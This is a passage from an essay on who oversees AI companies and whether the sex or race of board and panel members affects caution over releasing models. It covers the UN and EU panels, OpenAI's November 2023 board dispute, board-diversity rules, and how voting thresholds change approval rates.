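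The UN's scientific panel on AI has no power over companies. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its 40 experts publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military, but they don't set or enforce rules. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so similar warnings from the two panels would not be wholly independent.

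Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

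| Body | What it can do about a dangerous model | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Halt its release | 3 men, 1 woman (September 2024) |
| Anthropic's board | Oversee the company's managers | 4 men, 2 women, 1 vacancy (October 2026) |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most of the board | 4 men, 1 vacancy (October 2026) |
| EU scientific panel | Advise officials and send them alerts | 60 named experts, with no official count by sex |
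| UN scientific panel | Publish assessments | 21 men, 19 women |
| Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord | Monitor and report | No published figures |

The UN panel is the closest to an equal balance and has the least power over a release. Its makeup could still influence which harms governments hear about, which is more like noticing the lending error than voting on the research model. Neither the UN nor the Commission publishes a breakdown of members by race or ethnicity, so researchers have no official breakdown to use in testing the effect of race on these bodies. Both do limit how many members may come from one country.

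### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-known dispute on an AI company's board may be weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that women are more cautious. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's six-member board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two women, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, backed the removal, as did two men, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The remaining directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who lost the post of chairman the same day.

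Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed and joined two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, which made the board entirely male. These events alone don't establish that a board with women restrained the company and that the men who replaced them let it go ahead.

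The votes are weak evidence that gender mattered. Altman could be expected to oppose his own removal, and of the other five directors, only Brockman did not support it. Three of those five were men, so the one exception would be a man 60% of the time by chance alone. Independence from the company fits the votes just as well, because all three outside directors supported the removal.

Toner and McCauley also differed from other directors in ways unrelated to sex. Both advised a research centre on the governance of AI, and Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. D'Angelo ran a company that sold access to several developers' chatbots, while Altman and Brockman had spent years building OpenAI. A man with Toner's or McCauley's career might have voted the same way they did. The board also had an unusual mandate, because it controlled a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity. Its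 outside directors held no shares in the business, so they had less to lose than ordinary directors if the company's value collapsed.

The directors may not have been voting on technological risk. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board's distrust would be hard to separate from concern about safety.

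Later events are hard to explain by directors' sex alone. Within three days, under pressure from colleagues, Sutskever publicly regretted the decision to remove Altman and signed the employees' letter demanding his return. In March 2024 the board added three women, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and also reinstated Altman as a director. Over four months, women's share of the board had fallen from a third to zero and then risen to three-sevenths. To isolate the effect of sex, a researcher would need many boards with the same mandate and evidence, whose men and women had similar views and interests.

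### Rules that shape who sits on a board

Europe has the strongest rules on the sex of directors. Under a 2022 EU directive, large listed companies had until 30 June 2026 to give the under-represented sex at least 40% of non-executive seats or a third of all seats. Companies that miss the target must make their selection process transparent and normally choose the candidate from the under-represented sex when two are equally qualified. The directive covers companies with both a registered office and a stock-market listing in the EU, so it does not apply to the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic.

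American rules have mostly gone the other way. From 2021, Nasdaq required most of its listed companies to have at least two diverse directors, one a woman and the other a member of a racial minority or LGBTQ+, or explain why they did not. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight, holding that the regulator had no authority to approve it. Nasdaq has approved Anthropic's shares for listing, and without the court's decision Anthropic would probably have had to meet the rule or explain why it had not.

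In 2022, a California judge struck down the state's law requiring women on corporate boards, finding that the state had not adequately justified treating men and women differently. Another state judge had struck down a companion law on racial minorities and LGBTQ+ directors a month earlier. A government that wanted to require women on AI boards on the grounds that women are cautious would have to defend a similar distinction, with evidence weaker than many people assume.

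Expert panels follow less strict rules. Under its call for experts, the European Commission (2025) has to aim for gender balance on its AI panel "to the extent possible". In practice, it gave preference to the under-represented sex when candidates were equally qualified. At least 80% of the panel's members must come from the EU and its close trading partners, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

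Using gender to choose between equally qualified candidates has a limited effect on a panel's outlook, because candidates must first qualify on expertise. Women who join the EU panel this way will be specialists in subjects such as cyberattacks or model testing. Their outlook is likely to be closer to that of the men on the panel than to that of women in an opinion poll.

Independence rules may matter more for caution than demographic makeup does, since workplace injuries fell after American exchanges required boards to have a majority of independent directors. In its filing, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company", a status that lets it opt out of that Nasdaq requirement. The Trust's power to elect most of the board might have much the same effect as the requirement if it chooses people willing to disagree with the founders.

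### Choosing members by demographics to change caution

The strongest argument for choosing AI board members partly by sex or race is that a varied board may notice harms that would otherwise be missed. Critics can answer that a standing order to report error rates for every ethnic group would catch the lending error every time without taking up a seat, but such an order only covers harms that somebody has already thought of. The lending model might also mark down people who took years off to look after children or who write in a regional dialect, and a varied board is more likely to think of these possibilities. However, the benefit comes from members' experience, and sex and race are only rough guides to that. A company could also recruit someone who has spent ten years handling complaints from refused borrowers.

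Supporters also argue that diverse boards are more legitimate. AI companies make decisions that expose the whole public to danger, and people may reasonably object if only a small part of the public is represented among those who decide. The United Nations says its panel gives historically under-represented regions a voice. A critic might reply that women did not elect Daniela Amodei to speak for them, and that a few board seats do not amount to public consent. Still, people may accept a board's rulings more readily if its members do not all seem to come from the same narrow group.

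However, legitimacy is a poor reason to expect caution. Asian Americans were the most optimistic group in Pew's poll on AI, and they have as strong a claim to a seat as anyone else. A company that wanted a representative board would have to accept that some appointments might make the board bolder, even though passing over optimistic groups could keep it more cautious. Supporters who cite both legitimacy and caution have to say which matters more when the two conflict.

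Appointing a woman to make a board more cautious also treats her as a representative of her sex. Her colleagues may discount her warnings because they expected them, and take her approval as proof that a model is safe. They may also leave it to her to worry about risks, as men on Italian and Spanish hiring committees may have left it to women to guard against bias. A supporter could answer that a lone woman faces these assumptions whatever the reason for her appointment, and that appointing several women makes it harder to treat any of them this way. That is a good argument for appointing several women, but it doesn't justify giving any of them the job of being cautious.

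The case is weakest when it uses demographics to predict how a board member will judge risk. Any one trait is a poor guide to the views of Stubbs, who was appointed to Anthropic's Trust. He is a man, and men in American surveys tend to worry less. He is a physicist, and physical scientists saw less nuclear risk than life scientists did. He is also a grandfather who told Anthropic that he wants AI to benefit humanity in the long term. The other trustees would learn more by asking him what evidence he would want before a release.

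A company that wants more caution can also require more votes for approval. In the earlier example of nine men who each had a 60% chance of voting yes, replacing four of them with women as reluctant as those on the FDA's committees lowered the approval rate only from 73% to about 71%. Keeping the same nine men but requiring six votes instead of five would lower it to 48%, and requiring seven would lower it to 23%.

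The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of a stricter voting rule, because such a rule blocks good releases as well as bad ones. In the example of the research model, wrongly refusing release would mean an expected 2,000 more deaths if the staff's figures are right. A higher threshold also doesn't help a board that has overlooked a harm, since members won't vote against a release over a problem they haven't seen. It suits the catastrophic case, in which members know what they fear but disagree about how likely it is. Writing the burden of proof into the mandate or appointing directors with no stake in the company's growth would also suit that case.

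Supporters also reply that outsiders cannot easily verify these levers. Anyone can count the women on a board, but the agreement that governs Anthropic's Trust was still secret in October 2026, according to loops, and the people who write a mandate can usually rewrite it. But a company could also appoint three women for show, keep a chief executive who breaks ties, and announce that its board is now more careful. Publishing each member's vote and reasons, as the FDA does for its committees, would let outsiders judge the board's caution without guessing it from the members' sex or race.
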